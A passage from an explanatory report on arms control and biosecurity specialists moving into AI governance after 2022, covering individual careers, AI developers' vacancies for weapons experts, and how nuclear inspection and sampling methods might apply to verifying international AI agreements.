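# The movement of arms control and biosecurity experts into AI governance

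## What does it mean for experts to move into AI governance?

Arms control means agreements by which states limit the weapons they develop, build, deploy or use. Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and withstand the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous biological agents. AI governance is the rules, institutions and policy work that steer how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence, together with the safety testing that informs them. After 2022, some arms control and biosecurity specialists took jobs in AI governance. Others kept their posts and added AI to their existing work.

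The number of experts who did either is unknown. There is no known public register of the moves, and the evidence consists mostly of job advertisements, individual careers and the opinions of people with a stake in one field or the other. Job advertisements are also the main public record of what many of these specialists do week to week, but they list duties without showing how much time each takes.

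### The four specialisms

Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or monitoring, that the parties to an agreement keep it. Its best-known practitioners are inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who confirm that states use nuclear material for peaceful purposes. Musoke-Zawedde and Nicula-Golovei's *A Day in the Life of a Nuclear Safeguards Inspector* follows a team through one visit. In the morning the inspectors clear security and start reviewing the plant's records of its nuclear material. In the afternoon they put on protective clothing and spend four to six hours checking the records against the material itself, carrying up to 15 kilograms of equipment. They may examine the agency's seals for tampering, or stand on a bridge over a cooling pond and identify spent fuel assemblies through a camera while a colleague compares the result with the plant's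 report. They may also wipe surfaces with cotton swipes, which laboratories test for minute traces of nuclear material. According to the IAEA, a full inventory of a large plant can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks.

In 2021 about 280 inspectors spent a little over 14,600 days in the field, or roughly one day a week each, so even an inspector probably spends most of the year at a desk. Other verification jobs are diplomatic. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Officer* notice describes a first point of contact for questions about compliance with arms control agreements, who also follows political and military developments and works out what they mean for the United States.

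Nonproliferation covers efforts to stop weapons, and the materials and knowledge behind them, from spreading. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, places it at the earliest stage of a weapon's life, when states can still be kept from acquiring the underlying technology. A ban such as the one on landmines forbids the weapon but leaves the technology available. The daily work of nonproliferation is mostly paperwork and meetings. In one State Department job notice, the deputy director of an office that deals with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons supervises licensing, visa screening, sanctions and interdictions (the stopping of suspect shipments), clears instructions to diplomats, and must have experience negotiating with other countries.

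Export controls are legal limits on sending sensitive goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of the controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. A Commerce Department notice for a senior engineer at BIS lists the main duties as analysing licence applications, ruling on which control category a product falls into, and advising the expert group of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which several dozen states coordinate their control lists. The work can be very narrow. One notice on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, is for an electronics engineer to check whether a laser's beam quality, power output and spectral range match what the exporter declared. BIS also employs analysts who select foreign buyers for end-use checks, which are visits to confirm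 that goods went where the buyer promised. *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that the departments of Defense, Energy and State also take part in licensing decisions, so an export-control engineer and a nonproliferation officer may both review the same application.

Biosecurity work varies widely. A Johns Hopkins careers page lists work ranging from drafting legislation for a member of Congress to laboratory research at the highest level of containment. *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds designing cheaper respirators, persuading governments to stockpile protective equipment, and sequencing genetic material from sewage to catch outbreaks early. At companies that make DNA to order, biosecurity staff screen both the customers and the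 sequences. James Diggans, who runs policy and biosecurity at the manufacturer Twist Bioscience, told Big Think that if a customer who had published only on fungi suddenly ordered viral sequences, there would be a conversation before the order shipped.

### Who employs people in AI governance

The employers fall into four groups. The first is developers, the companies that train the most capable models. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* lists information security, policy and model evaluation among the governance work they do in-house. Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, pointed out that by April 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each written a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks from their models. To follow these frameworks, the companies need people who can recognise such risks, which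 is why they are interested in weapons specialists.

Government institutes run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, in this context mainly in hazardous fields. Britain's is the AI Security Institute. Its *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* job notice, which closed on 6 September 2026, describes a team in which virologists and bacteriologists work with machine learning engineers and long-standing specialists in chemical and biological policy. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Think tanks such as RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) write policy proposals. Independent evaluators, of which METR is the best known, test models but are not part of the companies that build them.

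These groups overlap with the older fields more than the word "move" suggests. 80,000 Hours includes BIS among the employers in technical AI governance because BIS administers the controls on AI chips. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, advises on both AI and biosecurity. An employer's name is therefore a poor guide to which field somebody works in, and a count of moves based on employers' names would miss some moves and include others that never happened.

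### Five things called "moving"

People use "move" to describe a job change, an added portfolio, contract work, an organisation's new AI programme, and a newcomer's choice of AI over an older field. These differ in how they can contribute to a drain, which here means a loss of capacity in the old field that would not have happened without the pull of AI work. The old field can lose a whole person through a job change or a newcomer's choice. The other kinds of move can reduce the hours or money available to it, but often do not.

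The clearest case is someone leaving a job in arms control or biosecurity for one in AI governance. The European Leadership Network's *Marina Favaro* profile describes Favaro as studying how emerging technologies affect arms control at a peace research institute in Hamburg. The Org's *Marina Favaro* entry, in a third-party staff directory, lists her at the AI developer Anthropic from January 2023. Her departure alone does not show that arms control is losing expertise, because people in these fields often change jobs. Johns Hopkins tells prospective biodefence workers that those who switch positions every three to five years tend to do well. A field loses little when a capable successor soon fills the post.

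A specialist with an added portfolio keeps their existing job and spends part of the week on AI. Christine Wormuth, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has argued for putting biosecurity high on the agenda of AI safety talks, and her leading proposal is to screen DNA orders. Screening is biosecurity work even without the link to AI, so her original field seems to have lost nothing. Nuclear experts could also do most of what Jones recommends without leaving their jobs. He wants them to invite AI company staff to policy workshops and unofficial diplomatic meetings, and to help refine the companies' risk frameworks. This work does take time, and an added portfolio becomes a drain on the original field when AI takes up more of the week and nobody takes over the work the specialist has dropped.

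Contract work is an even smaller move. A developer or evaluator pays a specialist for a defined task, such as probing a model for dangerous capabilities before its release, and the specialist then returns to their usual job. For example, a university virologist might spend two weeks a year marking a model's answers. The university would lose little of the virologist's time unless the contracts multiplied. By contrast, the AI Security Institute's virologist must work at least nine days a fortnight, so whoever takes that post has changed jobs, even if the subject is still viruses. Secondments to the institute are harder to classify, because secondees leave their usual jobs for the duration but may well return knowing more.

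Sometimes experts move into AI governance without changing employers, because their organisation takes up the subject. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California opened what it calls the Asilomar process with a conference of more than 100 people from governments, universities, weapons laboratories and AI companies. It plans a second conference for April 2027. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), who all hold positions at the center, describe the project in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*. Whether a programme like this takes resources away from nuclear and biological work depends on how it is funded. New money from a funder who cares about AI adds to what the center can do, but if the AI work has to come out of a fixed budget, some nuclear or biological project shrinks.

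A newcomer's choice of AI over an older field is the hardest move to see, because nobody resigns. 80,000 Hours recommends careers in biosecurity but tells its readers that it rates biological risk as less pressing than AI safety. A biology graduate who applies for an AI fellowship on that advice will never appear in a list of people who left biosecurity, yet enough such graduates would shrink the field within a decade. However, some of the fellowships that 80,000 Hours recommends are in AIxBio, the field's own label for work on risks and defences where AI meets biology, and a graduate who takes one has hardly rejected biosecurity. Other newcomers may choose AI because the older field has no job for them. Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* reports that career openings in nuclear policy narrowed as governments and philanthropies shifted their money to pandemics, AI and climate. A young analyst who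 went into AI after failing to find a nuclear post was not recruited away from the field, although funders' interest in AI may have contributed to the lack of posts.

### Why the story usually starts in 2022

Two events at the end of that year explain the date. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, requiring a licence for chips above a performance threshold. AI hardware then became part of export-control specialists' regular work, and some people at BIS took on AI responsibilities without changing jobs. In November OpenAI released ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* dates the growth of interest in regulating AI to late 2022 and 2023, and emphasises the role of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The first international AI safety summit was held at Bletchley Park in 2023.

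The date is still only a convenient marker, because some relevant work came before it. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, researchers at CSET were studying export controls on AI in 2019, when the subject was niche, and later testified to Congress about hardware controls. The CNAS report on AI and arms control came out on 12 October 2022, about seven weeks before ChatGPT. It reviews attempts at arms control from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties and concludes that success depends on how much states want restraint and how feasible restraint is, including whether they can verify each other's compliance. It then applies those tests to military uses of AI, but does not cover commercial chatbots and the companies behind them, which dominate AI governance today.

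A count that begins in 2022 will miss people who moved into AI governance earlier, and it can make a gradual shift look sudden. Favaro, for example, managed a research programme on emerging technologies at BASIC, a British arms control think tank, from 2020 to 2021, so her move was a smaller change than her job titles imply.

### Need and drain

The significance of this move depends on whether AI governance needed the skills these experts brought and whether the fields they came from suffered as a result.

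Opinion is divided on how much AI governance needs these experts. Jones argues that nuclear experts know how to manage escalation and build norms between rivals, and that AI governance lacks both verification and accountability. But he concedes much of the opposing case, acknowledging that states do not control AI as they control nuclear weapons and that no reliable tools exist for verifying limits on it. Shaw and colleagues write that some leading AI companies have begun hiring staff to think about the security consequences of their models, from a "shallow" pool of talent. Their view calls for some caution because they are nonproliferation scholars arguing for the value of their own field. 80,000 Hours says the shortage is of people with a quantitative background, above all in computer science and machine learning. If that is right, a treaty lawyer or a former inspector may be useful without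 having the skills AI governance most lacked. Its guide to policy research does name biosecurity as one kind of subject knowledge worth having.

Pacific Forum argues that the nuclear policy profession has been hollowed out because the sense of nuclear risk has declined and money has moved to other issues, including AI and pandemics. Biosecurity would therefore have benefited from the same shift.

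Whether AI governance needs these experts' skills and whether their old fields are left short of them are separate questions. If a testing team with no virologist hires one from a public health laboratory that then cannot fill the post, the answer to both is yes. If the laboratory has three good applicants for the vacancy, the testing team's need is just as real, but there is no drain. The worst outcome would be for AI employers to hire arms control specialists whose knowledge turns out not to transfer, while the offices they left go short of staff. Each question therefore needs its own evidence. A series of AI vacancy notices for virologists is some evidence of what AI employers want, but finding out whether a public health laboratory is missing one requires the laboratory's staffing records.

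## Who moved after 2022, and what were AI employers looking for?

Public sources identify only a handful of the specialists who moved into AI governance after 2022. Most of the information about them comes from biographies on their employers' websites, which list past jobs but rarely give reasons for leaving. Demand for these specialists is easier to document because AI companies advertise their vacancies and often state the salary. There are almost no counts of how many people moved. Two fellowship class lists from 2024, with 46 people on them, offer a starting point for a count but are not enough to establish a total.

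### Documented moves

Marina Favaro joined Anthropic in January 2023, within about two months of ChatGPT's release. The Org lists her as a senior policy analyst. In arms control, she had specialised in technology rather than treaties or inspections. According to BASIC, her methods included horizon scanning and scenario building, which are used to think through technologies that have yet to mature. She had earlier studied space governance and cybersecurity at RAND Europe, and she has a postgraduate qualification in applied data science. An AI company could probably use most of these skills without retraining her.

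BASIC's page does not mention Anthropic, so the January 2023 date depends on The Org, whose entry may be out of date about her present job. She had left BASIC in 2021, so if arms control lost anything by her move to AI, the loss was to the Hamburg peace research institute where she worked next.

Jasper Götting trained as a laboratory virologist and then worked on hardware for preventing pandemics, according to his employer, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. He joined SecureBio in spring 2024 to help lead a test of how well AI models handle hazardous virology, and later headed its AI group's research. Donoughe announced his appointment as the group's director in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*. Andrew Liu, who runs the group's applied research, also has a biosecurity background, including work on screening DNA orders and tracing engineered organisms back to their makers.

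Both men now do AI safety testing, but they still work on biological dangers at a biosecurity organisation. A count of people who left biosecurity for AI would include them if it went by task, but not if it went by employer. Mueller writes that the AI programme began in response to demand from AI developers, so these jobs would probably not exist without AI. It is unclear whether Götting would otherwise have kept working on pandemic hardware.

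Rebecca Hersman came from a much more senior position. Until January 2025 she directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction. It had more than 2,200 staff and over $2.4 billion in programmes. Before that she ran the Project on Nuclear Issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, lists her as a senior research scholar in its profile *Rebecca Hersman*.

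The move seems to be only a partial change of job, because Hersman has other commitments. She is also an independent consultant and a member of the adjunct staff at RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses. RUSI's *Rebecca Hersman* lists her as a distinguished fellow in proliferation and nuclear policy at RUSI, a British defence think tank. She evidently still spends some of her time on nuclear work, though none of these pages gives the split. Her departure from the Pentagon agency also coincided with a change of US administration, when many senior officials leave, so AI may not have been why she left government.

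Chris McGuire, once the State Department's lead expert on US–Russian nuclear arms control, moved into AI through his government work on semiconductor export controls. From 2022 to 2024, he was deputy senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, which advises the president, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' profile *Chris McGuire*. He is now a senior fellow for China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Its biography of him also lists a post as director for research and analysis at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body that closed in 2021, so he was working on AI before the movement is usually said to have started.

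Some of their peers took jobs outside AI. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the National Security Council's senior director for arms control, disarmament and nonproliferation, talked about AI with McGuire on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Nukes and AI*. But he had stayed in the nuclear field, taking a policy role at Sandia, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and a position at MIT.

Export-control officials can also move to other private employers. Semicon Leaders Asia's *Beacon Global Strategies Launches New Export Control Practice* (2026) reported in January that Kevin Kurland, a former principal deputy assistant secretary at BIS, had joined the advisory firm as it opened the practice. Such a move takes an experienced official out of government but not into AI governance. One case cannot show whether advisory firms or AI employers attract more people from BIS.

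Government AI institutes are harder to study through the careers of their staff. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute advertised a job for a virologist, but the advertisement does not show whether anyone took the job or who that person was.

### Borderline cases

Seth Donoughe, Götting's predecessor, directed the AI group at a biosecurity organisation, but his background was in basic biology. He had spent 16 years as a research biologist studying evolution and cells, and was a postdoctoral researcher in Chicago when Mueller met him in February 2024. His move took a researcher from basic biology, not from biosecurity, which arguably gained one.

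Mueller adds that the biologists and engineers Donoughe recruited had passed up better-paid jobs at biotech and AI companies. He is praising his own staff, so he may be exaggerating. If he is right, many of them would otherwise have worked in industry, and SecureBio's AI group drew few people away from other biosecurity work.

Donoughe's next move is even harder to classify. He left the directorship for RAND, where he planned to work on preparing for disruption that AI may cause, and stayed at SecureBio as a senior adviser. Mueller describes the RAND job as AI safety and biosecurity with a focus on emergency preparedness. Preparedness is one of biosecurity's oldest concerns, so one could record this as a move from AI testing towards biosecurity, which a count of only people entering AI would leave out.

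Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a weaker candidate for the list. He led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank with a large nuclear policy programme, until July 2026, and then became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* notes that he co-chaired a task force on nuclear proliferation while at Carnegie. But he is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and his job at Anthropic is to manage relations with governments. He was also active in AI governance before he joined the staff. He co-led a 2025 study that helped inform California's AI safety law, and from January 2026 he sat on the trust that holds Anthropic to its public benefit mission.

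One way to tell whether a move drained expertise from arms control is to look at what the old employer had to replace. Carnegie needed a new president after Cuéllar left, but not a new proliferation expert, so his move is almost no evidence of a drain, however prominent he is.

### Specialists who added AI to their work

Several nuclear specialists have started working on AI without leaving the nuclear field. Sarah Case Lackner, for example, was a senior nuclear security officer at the IAEA and is now a senior fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where she works on nuclear security and its interactions with AI and other technologies. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) examines the risks that the most advanced AI models pose to nuclear security.

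Much the same is true of Panda and Long (2026), who wrote background papers for a Federation of American Scientists project on AI and nuclear weapons. Ankit Panda held a nuclear fellowship at the Carnegie Endowment at the time, and Austin Long held one at MIT. Background papers take weeks or months to write, and both presumably went on with their other research. The Institute for Security and Technology also lists Long, with Hersman, among the contributors to its project on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders about nuclear weapons.

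James McKeon may be closer to a job change. In April 2025, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (Axios, 2025) quoted him on a new round of nuclear grants as a program officer for international peace and security at Carnegie, the grant-making foundation. By September 2026 he was helping to explain nuclear verification to AI specialists in *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), an essay he wrote with Panda. It mentions that he was preparing a new project. The two address AI verification researchers as a separate community, which suggests that they did not think they had joined it. Whether McKeon counts as having moved would depend on how much of his working week the new project takes up and whether he gives up nuclear work to do it.

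Training programs may produce more people like these. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* describes a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with the first cohort of the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator, which teaches mid-career national security professionals how AI works. Participants can take what they learn back to their offices, and some may also make contacts that lead to a job in AI.

In biosecurity, whole organisations have added AI to their agendas. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security answered a US government request for information on AI and biological risk in February 2024, and in June it published a preprint on which biological capabilities AI evaluations should test first. Its listed work on AI and biology continued until at least December 2025, when it included testimony. A list of people who changed jobs would not include the staff who did this work, or most of the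 outside scientists who write questions for SecureBio's tests. Mueller describes a large network of these scientists but doesn't say how many there are.

### How a count could work

These thirteen careers are not a representative sample, and they provide little evidence of how many people moved in total. Senior people and people with unusual appointments are more likely to have a public biography, and AI employers have more reason to publicize a hire than former employers have to announce a departure.

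The number of people working in AI governance is also uncertain, so even an accurate count of arrivals would be hard to express as a share of the field. In July 2026 Anthropic told Axios that it employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety. Axios did not report how many had come from arms control or biosecurity, and many people in safety jobs work on other problems.

Fellowship class lists are a better starting point because they are drawn up before anyone knows where the members' careers will lead. CSIS's *Nuclear Scholars Initiative Class of 2024* has 27 biographies, two of which mention work on AI. Catherine Appleby, a computer scientist at Sandia, was studying how language models perform when used to inform strategic decisions. Paul Cormarie, a policy analyst at RAND, worked mainly on deterrence in Europe but also on AI. CSIS's *Future Arms Control Experts Class of 2024* has 20 biographies,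 none of which mentions AI. Ashley Wiser is on both lists, so together they cover 46 people.

A researcher could look up each of the 46 at fixed intervals, such as every December, using employers' biographies and public career profiles, and classify each job by its duties. Leaving a nuclear post to write AI evaluations would be a job change, while joining an AI working group while still employed at Sandia would be an added portfolio. Two people should classify the jobs independently and compare their answers, since either classification could be reasonable in cases like Götting's.

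The count would also need to record people who left for consultancies, defence companies or other work. Following a class from about 2012 for the same number of years would show how many people left before AI employers were hiring. If 30 per cent of both the 2012 and 2024 classes had left nuclear work after four years, AI employers might have recruited people who would have left anyway. If 45 per cent of the 2024 class had left, and most of the extra departures were to AI, the case for a drain would be much stronger.

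The range of possible results would widen quickly if some people could not be found. Suppose that by 2028 four of the 46 had moved into AI governance and ten had left no public trace. The share who had moved could then be anywhere from about 9 per cent (4 of 46) to about 30 per cent (14 of 46). The ten would probably not be typical of the group, because people in classified jobs are less free to describe their work online than think tank analysts are.

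Wiser's entry shows why repeated checks are necessary. Neither of her 2024 biographies mentions AI, but the Institute for Security and Technology lists an Ashley Wiser in a working group on "competitive AI dynamics". If she is the same person, a check in 2024 would have found no work on AI, and a later one would have found that she had added AI to her portfolio. April Arnold worked for over a decade on the destruction of US chemical weapons, including treaty inspections, and then founded a firm that advises clients on "frontier risks". That phrase often includes AI, but her biography does not define it, so finding out whether her work covers AI would require a phone call.

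The two lists would miss many moves. None of the people described above is on either list, although Hersman once directed the CSIS project that runs the Nuclear Scholars Initiative. A count of biosecurity moves would need class lists from biosecurity fellowships. Contractors would be hard to spot, and graduates who chose AI before entering arms control or biosecurity would not be on any list. The lists also include people who were never arms control specialists, such as serving missile officers and a weapons systems engineer at Sandia. Counting them would make the share of specialists who moved look smaller than it is.

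Participants in the AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator would be easier to track, but they have already chosen to learn about AI. A high rate of moves into AI governance among them would therefore not apply to nuclear specialists in general.

### Vacancies and pay

A job advertisement is not evidence that anyone was hired, but one headline about an Anthropic vacancy implied that someone had been. On 21 January 2026, Konrad (2026), in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?*, reported that the company was looking for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. On 17 March, Semafor, relying on a BBC report, ran the story under the headline *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026). The Jerusalem Post, which also relied on the BBC, wrote that Anthropic was still seeking a candidate. Anyone who compiled a list of moves from headlines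 would have recorded a hire that nobody had confirmed.

The post called for a doctorate in chemistry, chemical engineering or a similar subject, and at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives. Applicants also had to understand how explosives could spread radioactive material in a "dirty bomb". The post was meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build such weapons.

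By July 2026 Anthropic had 32 openings for preventing misuse of its models. Axios' *Help wanted* quoted one for an analyst on radiological and nuclear harms, but others dealt with financial scams and cybercrime, so fewer than 32 were for weapons specialists. Axios gave no breakdown.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began looking for a nuclear expert in the autumn. *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the person hired would test whether the company's models could help with nuclear weapons proliferation. Applicants needed a doctorate in a field such as plasma physics or nuclear engineering, or equivalent experience, and a record of working with a US government laboratory. They also had to know the policy side of at least one of four subjects, among them nonproliferation and arms control.

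| Reported | Employer and post | Advertised pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Anthropic, policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives | $245,000–$285,000 | Konrad |
| January 2026 | OpenAI, research lead for chemical and biological risk | $460,000 or more, plus equity | Konrad |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, researcher on biological and chemical risks | Up to $455,000 | The Jerusalem Post |
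| July 2026 | OpenAI, researcher on biological and chemical risks | $295,000–$445,000 | Axios |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, 32 misuse-prevention openings | Mid to upper $200,000s | Axios |
| October 2026 | Google DeepMind, nuclear subject matter expert | $174,000–$252,000, plus a 15 per cent bonus | Wilkins |

OpenAI's January post was for a research lead and its later ones were for a researcher, so the lower figures later in the year may reflect a difference in grade rather than a fall in pay. With the bonus, DeepMind's range comes to about $200,000 to $290,000, close to what Anthropic was offering. OpenAI offered more than either, perhaps because its posts were research jobs and it had to compete with what AI companies pay other researchers.

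It is uncertain how much of a raise these salaries would be for someone at a nuclear or biosecurity nonprofit. A fair comparison would match each vacancy with a nonprofit job in the same city that required the same qualifications and years of experience. A chemist with a doctorate could also work in industry, so the nonprofit salary is not always the right baseline. Axios based its conclusion that talent was "flocking to the private sector instead of government" on vacancies and salaries, not on people who had left government.

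Some of the vacancies were temporary. Google DeepMind's *Chemist* notice offers a 12-month contract, and its *Nuclear Engineer (2 year Fixed Term Contract)* notice is for someone to write and run tests of models' knowledge of radiological and nuclear dangers. A chemist on a year's leave from a laboratory might return to it or take a permanent job at an AI company. DeepMind has also advertised for longer commitments. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, which lists jobs with a social purpose, carried a full-time DeepMind post in London to lead work on CBRN threats, filed under both AI safety and biosecurity.

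### What employers say they lack

Anthropic gave the most direct statement of need when it explained its vacancies. A spokesperson told Axios that the company regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its systems before releasing a model, and that it names the exact harm in a job title to attract the right candidates. In January, Konrad had searched LinkedIn for people in chemical weapons and explosives jobs at other AI start-ups and found none. A journalist's quick search is weak evidence, since people in such jobs may not advertise them, but the result is consistent with the specialism still being rare in AI companies.

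In their advertisements, AI employers mainly sought scientists who understand weapons. Google DeepMind required its nuclear expert to be familiar with at least one of arms control policy, nonproliferation or stockpile stewardship (the upkeep of existing warheads). For the chemist, it listed nonproliferation experience only as a preference, alongside knowledge of chemical weapons defence and some familiarity with machine learning.

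In its nuclear advertisement, DeepMind preferred candidates who could design tests that were demonstrably unclassified and free of export restrictions, using related civilian science as a stand-in for weapons topics. An evaluator cannot just ask a model how to design a warhead and mark the answer, because the correct answer may be secret. The evaluator has to find questions in open physics that call for similar knowledge, and must know which material is restricted. Former weapons laboratory staff are among the few people who have had to learn this, which helps to explain why a general physicist might not be enough.

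Prospects for outsiders look less encouraging across AI governance employers as a whole. 80,000 Hours, as noted earlier, says the main shortage is in quantitative skills. Some AI safety organisations receive hundreds of applications for a single vacancy and still leave posts open for months. Experienced applicants from other professions complain that recruiters look for familiarity with the AI safety community and have trouble judging credentials from outside it. Several people in AI safety told at least one applicant with a long career in public health that former government employees are too rigid for the work. These are individual accounts about professionals of many kinds, not arms control or biosecurity specialists in particular.

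The two accounts are compatible. A company that needs to know whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent has few substitutes for a chemical weapons specialist, so it will pay well for one. A policy team can much more easily choose a machine learning graduate over a former arms control negotiator. The 2026 vacancies are good evidence that AI developers wanted chemists and nuclear physicists, but they show little sign of similar demand for treaty inspectors.

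## Can arms control inspectors' skills be used to verify AI agreements?

Treaty inspectors are less likely to work for AI companies than for governments that have agreed to limit AI and want to know whether the other parties are complying. No international body yet has the power to inspect AI developers, so nobody has tested inspectors' skills on the job. The evidence consists of research papers, opinion and a small count of the papers' authors.

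Inspectors' skills in counting and securing physical objects would transfer well to the specialised chips that train AI models. Finding out what the chips have computed is a different problem, and most of its difficulties are in computer science.

### From declaration to judgement

Nuclear verification starts when states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, with each facility listing the type, quantity, form and location of its stock. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes an equivalent for data centres, the buildings that house AI chips. The operator would send a central authority a confidential list of its chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. A state could also declare its training runs, the long computations that produce new models. Krawec considers the hardware list a distant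 prospect because no authority can compel a company to submit one.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that even a false declaration is useful, because a state that hides some of its holdings must lie in detail, which gives inspectors more to check. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The agency concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. An analyst with that experience could compare a data centre's chip purchases and electricity use with its declared training runs in much the same way.

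Inspectors then carry out a baseline inspection to check the declaration against what is at the site. Nuclear inspectors count items, measure them, tip cans of material to feel their weight, and compare the building with its floor plan. At a data centre they would count chips and read serial numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as possible now but labour-intensive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that greater physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that is not ready.

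An inspector could not easily confirm that a chip works as its maker claims, because a chip with a hidden modification may look like any other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this check among its open research problems. It requires scanning the chip's internal layout and showing that it matches the published design.

Inspectors cannot be everywhere every day, so the IAEA leaves seals and cameras behind. If neither shows a disturbance, the earlier count still holds. The United States and the Soviet Union went further by stationing monitors at three missile assembly plants to check every departing vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar check for data centres, which would record the traffic between a data centre and the outside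 world. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead measures the current drawn by an Nvidia data-centre chip to check what its operator says it is doing.

Both methods are still at the research stage, and even ordinary surveillance equipment is a problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would ideally use the IAEA's tamper-proof cameras, but they are not for sale. It suggests a commercial model instead, though it could not confirm that the camera stamps its images with a time and place. A safeguards technician would immediately recognize that footage without a trustworthy time stamp could come from another day.

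These checks all take place at sites the state has declared, while challenge inspections cover undeclared sites. Under the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement with the IAEA, inspectors can visit nearly any location in a country and wipe surfaces for particles of nuclear material. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests what might prompt closer scrutiny of an AI developer: computing patterns that do not fit the declared work, credible reports from third parties, missing paperwork, or a training run above an agreed size. But a computation leaves no particles, so inspectors who arrived after the operator had removed the chips might find only an empty hall with a large power supply.

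Nuclear inspectors also repeatedly missed undeclared sites, because the IAEA's original system concentrated on declared ones. After Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, governments strengthened the system considerably. For AI, Baker and colleagues would look for hidden data centres partly through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. IAEA staff have relevant experience because they already interview people who work in nuclear programmes. These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state whose employees were loyal or good at lying.

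Inspectors can also look for hidden computing power by adding up what they can account for. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that the world's supply is finite, so the more of it inspectors can account for, the less a state can be hiding. Secret chip production would make the count unreliable, although it would also use up some of the state's money and skilled workers.

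Finally, somebody has to judge whether the state has complied. About once a year, IAEA analysts compare the state's reports with the agency's inspection findings and with other information, such as news reports and trade data. The agency's Board of Governors can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that an international network of AI safety institutes oversee audits of models above a computing threshold. Such a network could also judge whether states have complied with an AI agreement.

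Inspectors of an AI agreement would lack a standard to judge by. A nuclear analyst can ask a state to explain a missing quantity of plutonium, but governments have not agreed on a unit for measuring how dangerous a model is. According to Krawec, formal standards for verifying AI development do not exist. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even if inspectors could prove that a model had scored below some limit on a test, other experts would still have to work out whether the test measured the danger.

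### A skill that transfers: sampling

Inspectors rarely check everything. They pick items at random, and the mathematics is the same whether the items are fuel rods or computer records. Suppose a state has declared many thousands of records and 1 per cent of them are false. Each record an inspector picks has a 99 per cent chance of being true. The chance that 300 picks are all true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 per cent. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

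1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95, or about 95 per cent.

The result depends on the share of false records but barely on the total number. With a million records, 300 checks would do nearly as well as with 50,000. But if only one record in a thousand is false, the same 300 checks have about a 26 per cent chance of finding one, and the inspectors would need roughly 3,000 checks to get back to 95 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the state cannot predict which records the inspectors will choose, or alter those records once they are chosen. Inspectors have long experience of guarding against both, for example by arriving at short notice. The calculation further assumes that an inspector who picks a false record will always recognise it. If inspectors recognise only half of the false records they pick, the chance of catching the state falls to about 78 per cent, and they need about 600 checks to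 restore it.

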